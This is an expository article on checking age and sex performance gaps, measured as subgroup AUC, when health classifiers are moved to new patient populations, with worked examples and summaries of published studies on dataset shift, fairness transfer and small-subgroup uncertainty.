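# Age and sex performance gaps in health classifiers moved to a new population

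## Health classifiers, new populations and AUC by subgroup

A health classifier is a statistical model that uses clinic or survey data about a person, such as symptoms, laboratory values and age, to score how likely that person is to have a given condition. Developers usually build classifiers in settings where many patients have a confirmed diagnosis, but hospitals and public-health teams often want to use them on other patients, few of whom have one. The score may rank these new patients less well, and the decline may be uneven, for example larger for men than for women, or for people over 60 than for people under 40. AUC is the usual measure of ranking, so computing it separately for each age group and each sex is the natural way to look for this unevenness, but the results are easy to misread.

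### A symptom model moved to a new study

A laboratory test for a respiratory virus is slow and costs money, while a list of symptoms costs almost nothing, so a model that could predict the test result from the symptoms would be useful. Rehman, Aliapoulios and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptation for Infection Prediction from Symptoms*, brought together six studies that had recorded both symptoms and test results. The largest covered 21,907 emergency-department visits in New York, with 583 positive tests. The smallest, GoViral, had 520 observations from volunteers who reported symptoms online and took their own specimens. A team might train a model on the emergency-department visits and want to use it on volunteers at home, only a few of whom have been tested.

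Rehman and colleagues tried moves of this kind, and from the emergency department they failed. Training and testing within the emergency-department data gave the highest AUC of the six studies. Training on that data alone and testing on the other studies gave AUCs of about 0.5 or lower, no better than guessing. They had first resampled the source records to match the target's infection rate and its mix of symptoms, so those two differences probably explain little of the failure. A likelier culprit is meaning: "fever" in an emergency-department record and "fever" typed into a web form at home are different observations. (The within-study figure is somewhat flattering, because before training they gave everyone with the same symptom profile the majority result for that profile. The direction of the drop is easier to believe than its size.)

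The emergency-department patients, whose data trained the classifier, are the *source population*. The volunteers are the *target population*, the new patients on whom the team wants to use it. A *label* is a patient's confirmed outcome, here the virus test result. A *case* is a patient who has the outcome, and a *non-case* is one who does not. A *subgroup* is a set of patients who share an age band, a sex, or both, where "sex" means the male or female category in the record.

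*Dataset shift* is any difference between source and target in who the patients are, how people record the features (the model's inputs), or how the features relate to the outcome. In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) cite chest X-ray models that were unreliable for one sex when the training cohort over-represented the other. They also warn that collecting more data from a systematically biased source will not correct the bias.

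*Domain adaptation* means changing a model so that it works on the target population, using source data and whatever target data exist. The baseline is a *target-only model*, trained only on the few target labels. If an adapted model does no better, the source data have added nothing. Adaptation is *demographic-aware* when it uses age and sex to decide what to carry over from the source and what to learn afresh. *Population-aware Hierarchical Bayesian Domain Adaptation via Multi-component Invariant Learning* (Mhasawade, Rehman and Chunara, 2020) presents such a method for influenza, with ten subgroups formed from five age bands and two sexes (the paper uses the term "gender").

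### AUC by counting pairs

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counted as half. To compute it, pair every case with every non-case. A pair earns 1 if the case has the higher score, ½ if the two scores are equal and 0 if the non-case has the higher score. Then

AUC = (sum of the pair scores) ÷ (number of cases × number of non-cases).

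Take three cases with scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four non-cases with scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes twelve pairs.

| | Non-case 0.7 | Non-case 0.4 | Non-case 0.3 | Non-case 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Case 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Case 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |

The pairs total 9½ points out of 12, so AUC is 0.79. With only seven patients, one patient's score can change AUC a lot. If the third case had scored 0.2 instead of 0.4, its row would total 1 and AUC would be 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67.

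AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate (the share of cases the model flags) against the false positive rate (the share of non-cases it flags) as the threshold for flagging varies. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, explained to radiologists that this area equals the share of pairs, each made of one case and one non-case, in which the case gets the higher score, with ties counted as half. In their example, one reader rated 109 CT images, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The images made 2,958 pairs, and both methods gave an area of 0.893. Ties matter on a scale this coarse, and about a tenth of the pairs were tied.

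An AUC of 1 means that every case outranks every non-case. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, as does assigning everybody the same score. Below 0.5, more pairs of a case and a non-case are in the wrong order than in the right one, and reversing the scores would turn an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7. In a new population, an AUC well below 0.5 can mean that a symptom positively associated with infection in the source population is negatively associated with it in the target. In a very small group, it can also be due to chance.

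*Subgroup AUC* is the same count, restricted to pairs in which both patients belong to the same subgroup. The term comes from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), which introduced it to check software that scores online comments for toxicity. A *one-class subgroup* is one whose patients are all labelled cases or all labelled non-cases. It has no pairs of a case and a non-case, so it has no AUC.

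The *AUC gap* is the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup AUC, unless two subgroups are named. Gaps in published health models can be wide. For undiagnosed hypertension in Peru, *Development and Temporal Validation of a Multinomial Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.786 in women and 0.711 in men, a gap of 0.075. The same model's AUC falls with age, from 0.766 at 18 to 39 to 0.703 at 40 to 59 and 0.610 at 60 and over, a gap of 0.156. The validation data included more than 77,000 people, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, which applied a model of patients' ability to manage everyday activities to a large nursing-home cohort, reports a similar decline with age. For one set of its models that predicted twelve months ahead, AUC was 0.808 in patients under 60 and 0.717 in those aged 80 and over.

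### How overall AUC can hide subgroup AUC

In most datasets, overall AUC includes pairs that compare a case from one subgroup with a non-case from another, so it isn't an average of the subgroup AUCs. These cross-subgroup pairs can make up most of the total.

A hypothetical test set has 100 younger patients, 10 of whom have the outcome, and 100 older patients, 50 of whom do. The model uses only age group, so every older patient gets the same score and every younger patient gets the same lower score. The 60 cases and 140 non-cases form 8,400 pairs of one case and one non-case.

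| Case | Non-case | Pairs | Score per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Younger | 50 × 90 = 4,500 | 1 | 4,500 |
| Younger | Older | 10 × 50 = 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Older | Older | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | ½ | 1,250 |
| Younger | Younger | 10 × 90 = 900 | ½ | 450 |

Overall AUC is 6,200 ÷ 8,400, or about 0.74. Within each age group every pair is a tie, so both subgroup AUCs are exactly 0.50. The model therefore can't help a doctor decide which of two older patients to test first. If the target population consisted only of older patients, overall AUC would drop to 0.50 even if the model and the disease stayed the same.

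Kallus and Zhou (2019) prove in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* that overall AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs found by comparing each group's cases with the non-cases of every group, including its own. The weight of each comparison is the share of all cases that come from the cases' group multiplied by the share of all non-cases that come from the non-cases' group. The further apart the groups' outcome rates, the more weight falls on pairs that a model can order correctly from group membership alone.

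Real models come close to the invented one. In *Development and temporal validation of a calibrated machine learning model*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) predicted which hospital patients would have a positive blood culture. They trained their model on one Chinese hospital's records from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on that hospital's 2024 records. The outcome rate was 14.29% in adults and 1.99% in children. Among records with a known age, AUC was 0.800 overall, but 0.679 within adults and 0.663 within children. A model given only whether the patient was an adult reached 0.721. By the paper's counts, about 56% of all pairs consisted of an adult and a child, and the full model must have ordered roughly nine in ten of those correctly to reach 0.800.

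Removing age from the inputs does not fix this. When Huang and colleagues retrained their model without age, its AUC was still 0.788 overall, compared with 0.673 in adults and 0.657 in children. They suggest that other laboratory values, and even which tests doctors order, may encode age. Something similar may happen with hypertension. In *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio...* (Yáñez-Sepúlveda, Becerra-Patiño and colleagues, 2026), removing age from a model of Chilean survey participants lowered its AUC of about 0.89 by only 0.027.

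Subgroup AUCs can also hide differences between groups, because they leave out pairs of patients from different groups. Kallus and Zhou fitted a heart-risk model to data from the Framingham study, and its AUC was 0.768 for both women and men. But the model ranked men with the coronary outcome above women without it in 79.5% of pairs, and women with the outcome above men without it in only 73.7%. This difference affects who waits longer if a clinic sees men and women in order of predicted risk.

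### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave AUC unchanged, although a patient at extreme risk of cancer would then look safe. In a milder case, Huang and colleagues' raw model predicted an average risk of 37.30% when 7.51% of records had the outcome. Rescaling brought the average to 7.44% without changing the ranking.

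AUC does not show how many errors a model makes at a given threshold. At a threshold of 5% risk, the blood-culture model caught 784 of 894 cases and raised 4,728 false alarms. At 20%, it caught 274 cases and raised 602 false alarms. The AUC is the same at both thresholds, so a hospital has to choose between them by comparing the harm of a missed infection with that of an unnecessary alert.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced *equalized odds*, a common fairness standard that requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across subgroups. A small AUC gap does not guarantee equalized odds. In the age-only model, for example, the two subgroup AUCs are identical, but a threshold between the model's two scores flags every older patient and no younger one. Both rates are therefore 100% in the older group and 0% in the younger, the largest gaps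 possible.

### The order of the work

Anyone moving a classifier to a new population should first compare the two populations. A different age mix can change overall AUC by itself, and differences in how people record a symptom need a different remedy from a shortage of patients in an age group. The next step is to measure AUC in each subgroup and report it with the number of cases and non-cases and a realistic range of uncertainty. A gap may reflect a fault in the model, or patients who are harder to tell apart with the available features, in which case retraining will not necessarily help. The model can be adapted once it is clear what needs to change and how many target labels are available. The adapted model should then be tested on target labels that were not used for adaptation, in every age and sex group that has enough of them, because overall AUC can improve while AUC for older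 men gets worse.

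## Finding out how the new population differs

When a model moves to a new population, the people, the measurements and the definition of the outcome can all change at once. Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, trained a diabetes model on 15,685 participants in NHANES, an American survey that examines people and tests their blood. They then applied it to 1,285,783 respondents to BRFSS, an American telephone survey. The telephone respondents were older, with a mean age of 55.1 against 49.0 in NHANES. About three-quarters of them counted as physically active, against one-quarter in NHANES, a difference that probably reflects how the surveys measured activity more than how people lived. The definition of diabetes also changed, from a diagnosis, diabetes medication or a high blood-sugar test in NHANES to only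 a self-reported doctor's diagnosis in BRFSS, so people with undiagnosed diabetes became non-cases.

The diabetes model's AUC fell from 0.794 in NHANES to 0.717 in the telephone survey, where it was 0.742 at ages 18 to 39 and 0.607 at 60 and over. Older people may have been harder to rank all along, or AUC may have fallen more for them after the move. Pall and colleagues report no subgroup AUC for NHANES, so we can't tell which. Retraining on the telephone survey might help with older patients, but a model can't learn to find undiagnosed diabetes from telephone answers.

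### Patients, features and outcomes

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, divide dataset shift into three parts. A *demographic shift* changes the mix of ages and sexes. A *covariate shift* changes how features arise in patients who are otherwise alike, as when two clinics photograph skin with different cameras. A *label shift* changes how often otherwise similar patients have the outcome, or how clinicians decide that they have it. (Many papers use "covariate shift" more narrowly, for a change in how common each set of features is while the outcome rate at each set stays fixed.)

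These parts often change together because one cause affects several of them. Schrouff and colleagues call a shift with several parts *compound* and give the example of a new imaging device. The device produces different images, and if some groups can get to it more easily than others, it also changes who is scanned and how many of those people are ill.

Changes in record-keeping can have the same effect. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) covers changes in when and what clinicians record. Suppose a hospital used to order a certain blood test only for patients who looked very ill, and now orders it for everyone. The patients and their illnesses are the same, but the average recorded result becomes more normal, and the presence of a result stops being a warning sign. Both the recorded features and their relation to the outcome have shifted. If doctors used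 to order the test mostly for older patients, the change could affect age groups unequally.

### What a change in outcome rates disturbs

Some shifts do not change subgroup AUC. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study a disease that becomes more common in some groups than in others while its presentation stays the same. Within each group, the cases have the same distribution of features in both populations, and so do the non-cases. Their scores therefore have the same distributions as well, so the group's true positive rate, false positive rate and AUC cannot change.

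Suppose a classifier flags 80% of cases and 20% of non-cases among both younger and older patients. In the source population, 10% of each age group has the outcome. In the target population, the rate is still 10% among younger patients but 30% among older ones.

| | Group with a 10% outcome rate | Group with a 30% outcome rate |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
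| Share of patients flagged | 26% | 38% |
| Share of flagged patients who are cases | 31% | 63% |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds in both populations. In the new population it no longer satisfies *demographic parity*, which requires it to flag the same share of each group, or *predictive parity*, which requires the same share of flagged patients in each group to be cases. In simulations by Asiaee and Aryan, the equalized-odds gap stayed at about 0.03 however far the outcome rates moved, while the demographic-parity gap grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. They also prove that a classifier that does better than chance in both groups can't satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of outcome rates unless the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly. Overall AUC can also change because it depends on the groups' outcome rates.

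The guarantee for equalized odds requires P(X | Y, A), the distribution of the model's inputs X among patients with the same outcome Y and the same age and sex A, to be identical in the source and the target. This condition fails if the target clinic sees milder cases, or if its patients describe fever differently. It can also fail when the age bands are wide. If "60 and over" means mostly people in their sixties in the source and mostly people in their eighties in the target, the cases in that band will probably look different.

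Schrouff and colleagues list the same condition for equalized odds and add two others. The demographic-parity gap stays the same if P(X | A) is the same in both populations. The error rate among patients with the same inputs stays the same if P(Y | X) does, but the average error rate can still rise because patients whose inputs make them hard to classify may be more common in the new population.

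### Testing one variable at a time

Schrouff and colleagues find out which parts of a shift are present by testing whether each variable still differs between the populations once its causes match.

The first step is to draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. If a model diagnoses a disease from symptoms, the arrow runs from the outcome to the features, because the disease causes the symptoms. If it predicts a future illness from risk factors, the arrow runs from the features to the outcome. Age and sex usually have arrows to both the features and the outcome. The graph determines what the test has to hold constant, so a mistake in the graph can produce a wrong answer.

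Age and sex have no causes in the graph, so the team can compare their distributions in the two populations directly. For any other variable, the team trains a small classifier to predict which population a patient comes from, using only that variable's causes. Each patient then gets a weight equal to 1 divided by the estimated probability of belonging to their own population. Patients whose causes are more typical of the other population therefore count for more, and the weighted causes have the same distribution in both populations.

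Suppose the source has 800 younger and 200 older patients and the target has 200 younger and 800 older. In both, 10% of younger and 30% of older patients have the outcome. The overall outcome rates are 14% in the source and 26% in the target, and the difference comes entirely from the age mix. Weighting the patients by age removes it. A younger patient has an 80% chance of coming from the source, so each younger source patient gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and each older source patient gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. In the target, younger patients get a weight of 5 and older patients 1.25. Each age group then counts for half of each population, and the weighted outcome rate is 20% in both. If 40% of the older target patients had the outcome instead, the weighted target rate would be 25%, and the remaining five-point difference would suggest a label shift.

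The last step is to check whether the remaining difference could be due to chance. Schrouff and colleagues repeat the weighting and comparison on many random resamples of the data and test whether the results centre on zero. They estimate the weights on one set of patients and compare the variable on another, and they cap the weights at 10 so that a few unusual patients don't dominate. A photograph has too many pixels to compare one by one, so they replace it with the output of a model trained on the source data to predict the diagnosis.

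They tried the test on skin-clinic data where they knew the answer. When they compared the source with itself, using 10,000 samples for the weights and 1,000 for the comparison, the false-alarm rate was between 2% and 8.5%, against an intended 5%. The rate became more erratic as they reduced the number of samples used for the weights towards 100. When they removed younger acne patients from one copy of the data, the test correctly detected the change in age and in acne, and found none in the photographs.

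Another check is less reassuring than they suggest. They shuffled the diagnoses in one copy, which attached them to the wrong photographs, so acne, for instance, now came with pictures of eczema. The test found a change in 19 of 27 conditions but none in the photographs that go with each condition. They count this as a success because they had not altered the photographs themselves, but the shuffling had changed which photographs went with each condition. The test may have missed this because it compares a single average across all conditions, in which opposite changes can cancel out.

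A result of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, and Schrouff and colleagues advise using the test to find problems rather than to confirm that a feature is stable. This matters most when few target patients have labels. Without any labels, a team can still compare age, sex, and the features of patients of the same age and sex between the two populations. If those features differ, the disease may be more common in the target population or the features may arise differently, and the team needs labels to tell which. Asking the people who fill in the records how they do it may reveal more than a test on 50 labeled patients.

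*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a newer test that starts from the drop in performance instead. It first looks for any subgroup in which performance dropped a lot, checking separately for drops due to changes in the features and drops due to changes in the outcome given the features. It then looks for small sets of variables whose shift could account for the drop. The test keeps every candidate explanation that the data don't rule out, so a small sample tends to leave many.

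### Skin photographs and intensive care

Schrouff and colleagues applied their test to two models whose performance gaps had changed in a new population. Both results concern accuracy, not AUC.

The first model classified skin conditions from photographs, age and sex, choosing among 26 common conditions and an "other" category. It was trained on 12,024 consultations from the source, a remote dermatology service with 17 sites in two US states. The target was 1,843 remote consultations in Colombia. The table gives top-3 accuracy, the share of consultations in which the right condition was among the model's top three predictions, averaged over ten training runs.

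| Age | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% (563 consultations) | 81.9% (314) |
| 30–44 | 88.4% (548) | 80.2% (340) |
| 45–64 | 88.9% (619) | 74.7% (419) |
| 65–89 | 87.8% (194) | 69.0% (226) |

The largest gap between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. Nobody testing the model in the United States would have predicted this increase. Accuracy for women and men fell by similar amounts, to 79.0% and 79.9%.

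The test found all three parts of a shift. The Colombian patients were somewhat older, with a median age of 44 against 40. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 conditions differed in frequency. The photographs differed even among patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. Older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth, had a median of five pictures in Colombia and three in the United States, although that comparison includes only 18 Colombian patients. The mix of conditions can't fully explain the age gap, because the age pattern also changed within single conditions. For seborrhoeic keratosis, accuracy rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States.

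In skin-cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, the same model did worse still for older patients. Its top-3 accuracy was 87.5% for patients aged 18 to 29 and 66.2% for those 65 and over. The frequency of 25 conditions differed there. Biopsies confirmed some of the diagnoses, whereas clinicians supplied the American ones, and the test can't detect this difference in label quality. Adding the Australasian data to the training set did not make the set match Colombia either, because the addition introduced a new mismatch in how common the cancers were.

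The second model used a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict a stay of more than three days. The source population was 17,641 patients in the general medical, surgical and trauma units of one Boston hospital, and the target was 10,442 patients in its two cardiac units. The gap between the sexes rose from 1% to 2.7%. The largest age gap was about 7% in both populations, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worst served in the general units and among the best served in the cardiac units. A team that checked only the size of the age gap would have missed this change.

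The cardiac patients were older than those in the general units, and 65% were men, compared with 50%. After matching for age and sex, five of 30 pre-existing illnesses differed in frequency, and treatments still differed after matching for those illnesses as well. The test found no further difference in laboratory values, vital signs or length of stay after matching for the recorded factors that affect them. Schrouff and colleagues point to the reason for admission as the common cause, since it affects illness, treatment and length of stay, and the model had no access to it.

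### Fairness corrections made before the move

One precaution is to remove the gaps in the source population, where labels are plentiful, and hope that the model stays fair after the move. Schrouff and colleagues tried this with the intensive-care model, adjusting its predictions so that error rates matched across age groups in the general units. In those units, the equalized-odds gap nearly disappeared, and the accuracy gap between age groups fell from 7% to 0.8%. In the cardiac units, the same correction raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4%. The reversed age pattern is a likely reason, since an adjustment that helps an age group in units where the model serves it badly can overcorrect in units where the model already serves it well. According to their analysis, a correction made on the source is guaranteed to carry over only in special cases, mostly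 when only the demographic mix has changed.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied the same question on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on images from Boston, many of them with methods meant to reduce unfairness, and tested them on data from five other collections. They measured fairness as the gap between groups in how often a model missed disease. Models with a high overall AUC in Boston tended to have a high one elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lung, models with small age gaps in Boston also had small ones elsewhere (correlation 0.98). But in five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, the correlation was negative, so the models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair outside it.

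They also trained skin and eye models, and the fairness methods narrowed those models' gaps while reducing AUC only slightly. But they tested these models only on their own datasets, so this doesn't show that the improvement would last in a new clinic. When choosing an X-ray model using only source data, picking the one whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, sex and race led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps on outside data than picking the one with the smallest source gap.

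Yang and colleagues also split a target gap into its parts by simple subtraction:

gap in the target = gap in the source + (change in the first group − change in the second group).

One of their models, trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no abnormality, wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate at Stanford. In Boston the error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, leaving the women's rate 3.2 points above the men's. Nearly all of that gap appeared when the model was moved, so fixing the model at Stanford could not have prevented it. Subtracting the source figure from the new one also works for subgroup AUC, provided that someone has measured it in the source population.

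Training without diagnostic labels doesn't avoid the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays and the text of their reports. The test used 39,053 images from Alicante in Spain and covered the 48 findings that had more than 100 images and an AUC of at least 0.7. The rate at which the model missed a finding differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 of the 48 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 of them.

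The largest sex gap, 24.1 points, was for multiple nodules. Only 102 images showed that finding, so the uncertainty must be much wider than the published range of 22.5 to 26.0. The pattern across dozens of findings is stronger evidence than the gap for any one of them. But these are gaps in error rates at a chosen threshold, not in AUCs, and without figures for the same findings in the source population, nobody can say how much of the gap the move to Spain produced.

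### AUC by age and sex after a move

Several recent studies do report AUC by age and sex in the target population. Besides the diabetes study, *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tested a model that reads heart tracings, and *Machine learning-based early warning system for hemodynamic deterioration in cardiovascular ICU patients* tested a model that warns of failing circulation. The last row gives the Barthel index models that predict three months ahead without using an earlier assessment of the patient's abilities.

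| Model | Men | Women | Youngest band | Oldest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.723 | 0.712 | 0.742 (18–39) | 0.607 (60 and over) |
| Heart tracings | 0.778 | 0.801 | 0.773 (under 65) | 0.732 (80 and over) |
| Failing circulation | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.849 (under 65) | 0.840 (65 and over) |
| Barthel index | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.631 (under 60) | 0.582 (80 and over) |

The sexes are within 0.025 of each other in every row, and the age gap is larger than the sex gap in every row, though only just for failing circulation. These samples are large enough for even small differences to be real. (Pall and colleagues call their sex difference non-significant, but their own confidence intervals for men and women don't overlap.)

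The Barthel result is the most surprising, because the model did no worse for women than for men in the target population even though men contributed 96.8% of the source records. The source data came from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and the target was a nursing-home population in which women contributed 63.0% of the records. Mean AUC fell from 0.761 in the source to 0.595 in the target. Since nearly all the source records belonged to men, 0.761 must be close to the figure for men, so AUC for men also fell by about 0.17. A shortage of women in the training data can't explain a fall of that size among men. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* lists other possible causes, including differences in coding, in clinical measurement and in how the researchers assembled the two cohorts.

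The largest gap may also lie somewhere other than age or sex. Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, took a model that predicts prolonged opioid use after surgery and moved it from Stanford's patients to 397,150 veterans. Overall AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.70. At Stanford the model ranked patients about equally well within every subgroup, but among veterans its AUC was 0.68 for those without earlier opioid prescriptions and 0.63 for those with them. Overall AUC was higher than both figures because it also compares patients from different subgroups, and the model ranked those pairs more accurately.

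Naderalvojoud and colleagues attribute the decline largely to the outcome rate, which rose from 14.7% to 34.3%. A change in outcome rates alone would not have changed AUC within each group, so the features of cases or non-cases must have changed too. The study did not examine such shifts. Retraining on the veterans' own records raised overall AUC to 0.82, but disparities remained by earlier opioid use, severity of other illness and ethnicity.

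## Computing AUC in small and one-class subgroups

A clinic that starts using a classifier on new patients may have only ten or twenty confirmed outcomes for women over 60. If only one of those outcomes is positive, AUC can fall anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on that patient's score, and if all of them are negative, AUC is undefined.

### One case, or none

In *Human-Centered Multi-Sensor Framework for Identifying Driving Patterns Associated with Cognitive Decline*, Moshfeghi, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026) recorded the driving of 51 people aged 65 and over in South Florida. Ten of them had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or reasoning greater than normal ageing causes but less severe than dementia. The model combined data from sensors in the cars with facts about the driver, including age and sex (which the paper labels "Gender"), and had an overall AUC of 0.698.

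| Subgroup | Drivers | Cases | Pairs of a case and a non-case | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 23 | 9 | 9 × 14 = 126 | 0.429 |
| Men | 28 | 1 | 1 × 27 = 27 | 0.000 |
| Aged 65–72 | 11 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Aged 73–79 | 28 | 7 | 7 × 21 = 147 | 0.667 |
| Aged 80 and over | 12 | 3 | 3 × 9 = 27 | 0.630 |

The youngest band is a one-class subgroup. All eleven of its drivers are unimpaired, so there are no pairs of impaired and unimpaired drivers to compare, and AUC can't be computed. We can't tell from them whether the model would rank an impaired driver of their age higher. Computing an AUC for this band would require at least one impaired driver from it, whatever model or software is used.

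The AUC of 0.000 for men, the lowest possible value, is based on only one impaired man. With a single case, AUC is the share of non-cases that the case outranks, and this man scored below all 27 unimpaired men. If the scores had been random, he would have been equally likely to hold any of the 28 possible ranks, so the AUC would have been exactly 0 or exactly 1 about 7% of the time.

When Moshfeghi and colleagues used only the sensor data, AUC for men rose to 0.667 because the same man now outranked 18 of the other 27. This change in one man's rank is not a large improvement in fairness, and the model still failed to flag him.

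Overall AUC is higher than the AUC for either sex because it also includes pairs of a woman and a man. The model ordered 286 of the 410 pairs in the whole sample correctly, and only 54 of those 286 were same-sex pairs. Most of the rest must have paired an impaired woman with an unimpaired man. Nine of the ten cases were women, so a model could do well on those pairs by scoring women higher than men. Without sex as an input, overall AUC fell to 0.598.

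AUC also moves in coarse steps in small subgroups. Among the drivers aged 80 and over, each of the 27 pairs contributes 0.037, so, ties aside, the next possible value above 0.630 is 0.667. Each person belongs to many pairs, so changing one score can move AUC by several steps, up to 1 divided by the number of cases if the person is a case, or 1 divided by the number of non-cases otherwise. With three cases, a change in one case's score can shift AUC by as much as a third, so the third decimal place is meaningless.

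### How one-class subgroups arise

Suppose 10% of a subgroup has a condition, and a clinic confirms the outcome for ten people picked at random. The chance that none of them has the condition is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and the chance that exactly one does is about 39%. So about three times in four, the clinic either can't compute an AUC or gets one that depends on how the classifier ranks a single case against the other nine people.

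| Labels in the subgroup | Chance of no case if 10% have the outcome | Chance of no case if 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 30 | 4% | 55% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 13% |

The right-hand column is realistic. About 2% of the children's records in the blood-culture study described earlier had a positive result.

If patients are divided by age and sex into ten subgroups, with ten labels in each and a 10% outcome rate, there is a 98.6% chance that at least one subgroup has no cases, so its AUC can't be computed. Splitting the labels between training and testing increases the risk. A subgroup with twenty labels has no cases 12% of the time, but if a team uses ten labels to adapt the model and ten to test it, at least one of the halves has no cases 58% of the time.

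A subgroup can also contain only one class for reasons other than chance. If doctors test young adults only when they are plainly ill, the young adults with labels may all be cases. Some conditions are also rare at some ages.

Since AUC doesn't depend on the outcome rate, a team can add cases from another source, such as a laboratory's list of positive results, without biasing the estimate, as long as the added cases resemble the subgroup's other cases. Patients who reached the list because they were severely ill are probably easier for the model to distinguish from non-cases, which would inflate the AUC.

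### Harm to training and harm to testing

A subgroup without cases does different damage depending on where the gap in the labels falls.

If a subgroup has no cases in the training data, the model may learn that nobody in it gets ill. If an ordinary logistic regression has a separate term for that subgroup, fitting drives the term towards minus infinity and the predicted risk for everyone in the subgroup towards zero. Many models use penalties on large coefficients, which limit this effect but do not remove it. The AUC within the subgroup may not suffer, because lowering everybody's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, and the symptoms that identify cases in other subgroups may also identify them in this one. The lower scores instead harm calibration, distort comparisons with other subgroups, and push more cases below the threshold for flagging.

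AUC is undefined for a subgroup that contains only cases or only non-cases, so it can't show whether the model works well for that subgroup. The team can still estimate the false positive rate from a subgroup of non-cases, or the true positive rate from a subgroup of cases.

Both problems affect the result for the one impaired man in the driving study. Moshfeghi and colleagues used leave-one-out testing, in which they trained a model on 50 drivers, scored the remaining one, and repeated this until every driver had a score. The model that scored him was therefore trained on only nine impaired drivers, all of them women. His low score may reflect the lack of impaired men in the training data or something peculiar to him.

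More men in the test data would have given a reliable estimate of the model's performance in men, but the model would still have been trained without any impaired men. Adding the extra men only to the training data might have improved the model, but nobody could have measured by how much. A team with few labels has to decide how to divide them between training and testing. Borrowing information from other subgroups can ease the shortage only to the extent that those subgroups are similar.

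### The standard error of AUC

The *standard error* of AUC is roughly how far the figure from a sample of a given size tends to fall from the figure that an unlimited number of similar patients would give. Hanley and McNeil give this formula, in which *A* is AUC, *m* is the number of cases and *n* is the number of non-cases:

SE = √{ [ A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] ÷ (m × n) }

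Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen cases both outrank one randomly chosen non-case. Q₂ is the probability that one randomly chosen case outranks two randomly chosen non-cases. The formula needs both terms because pairs share patients. A case with an extremely low score is misranked in all of its pairs, so 100 pairs built from 25 patients carry much less information than 100 pairs with no patients in common.

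Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error depends very little on the exact shape of the score distributions, which allows a shortcut: Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A). At an AUC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.640. For 5 cases and 20 non-cases,

SE = √{ [ 0.16 + 4 × 0.027 + 19 × 0.071 ] ÷ 100 } = 0.13.

For 100 cases and 400 non-cases, the same calculation gives 0.03.

| Cases | Non-cases | Standard error at an AUC of 0.80 |
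|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.119 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.028 |

The precision of an AUC estimate depends mostly on the number of people with the rarer outcome. Adding 1,980 non-cases to the smallest sample barely reduces the standard error, whereas adding 15 cases nearly halves it. A report that gives a subgroup's size but not its number of cases therefore omits the count that most affects precision.

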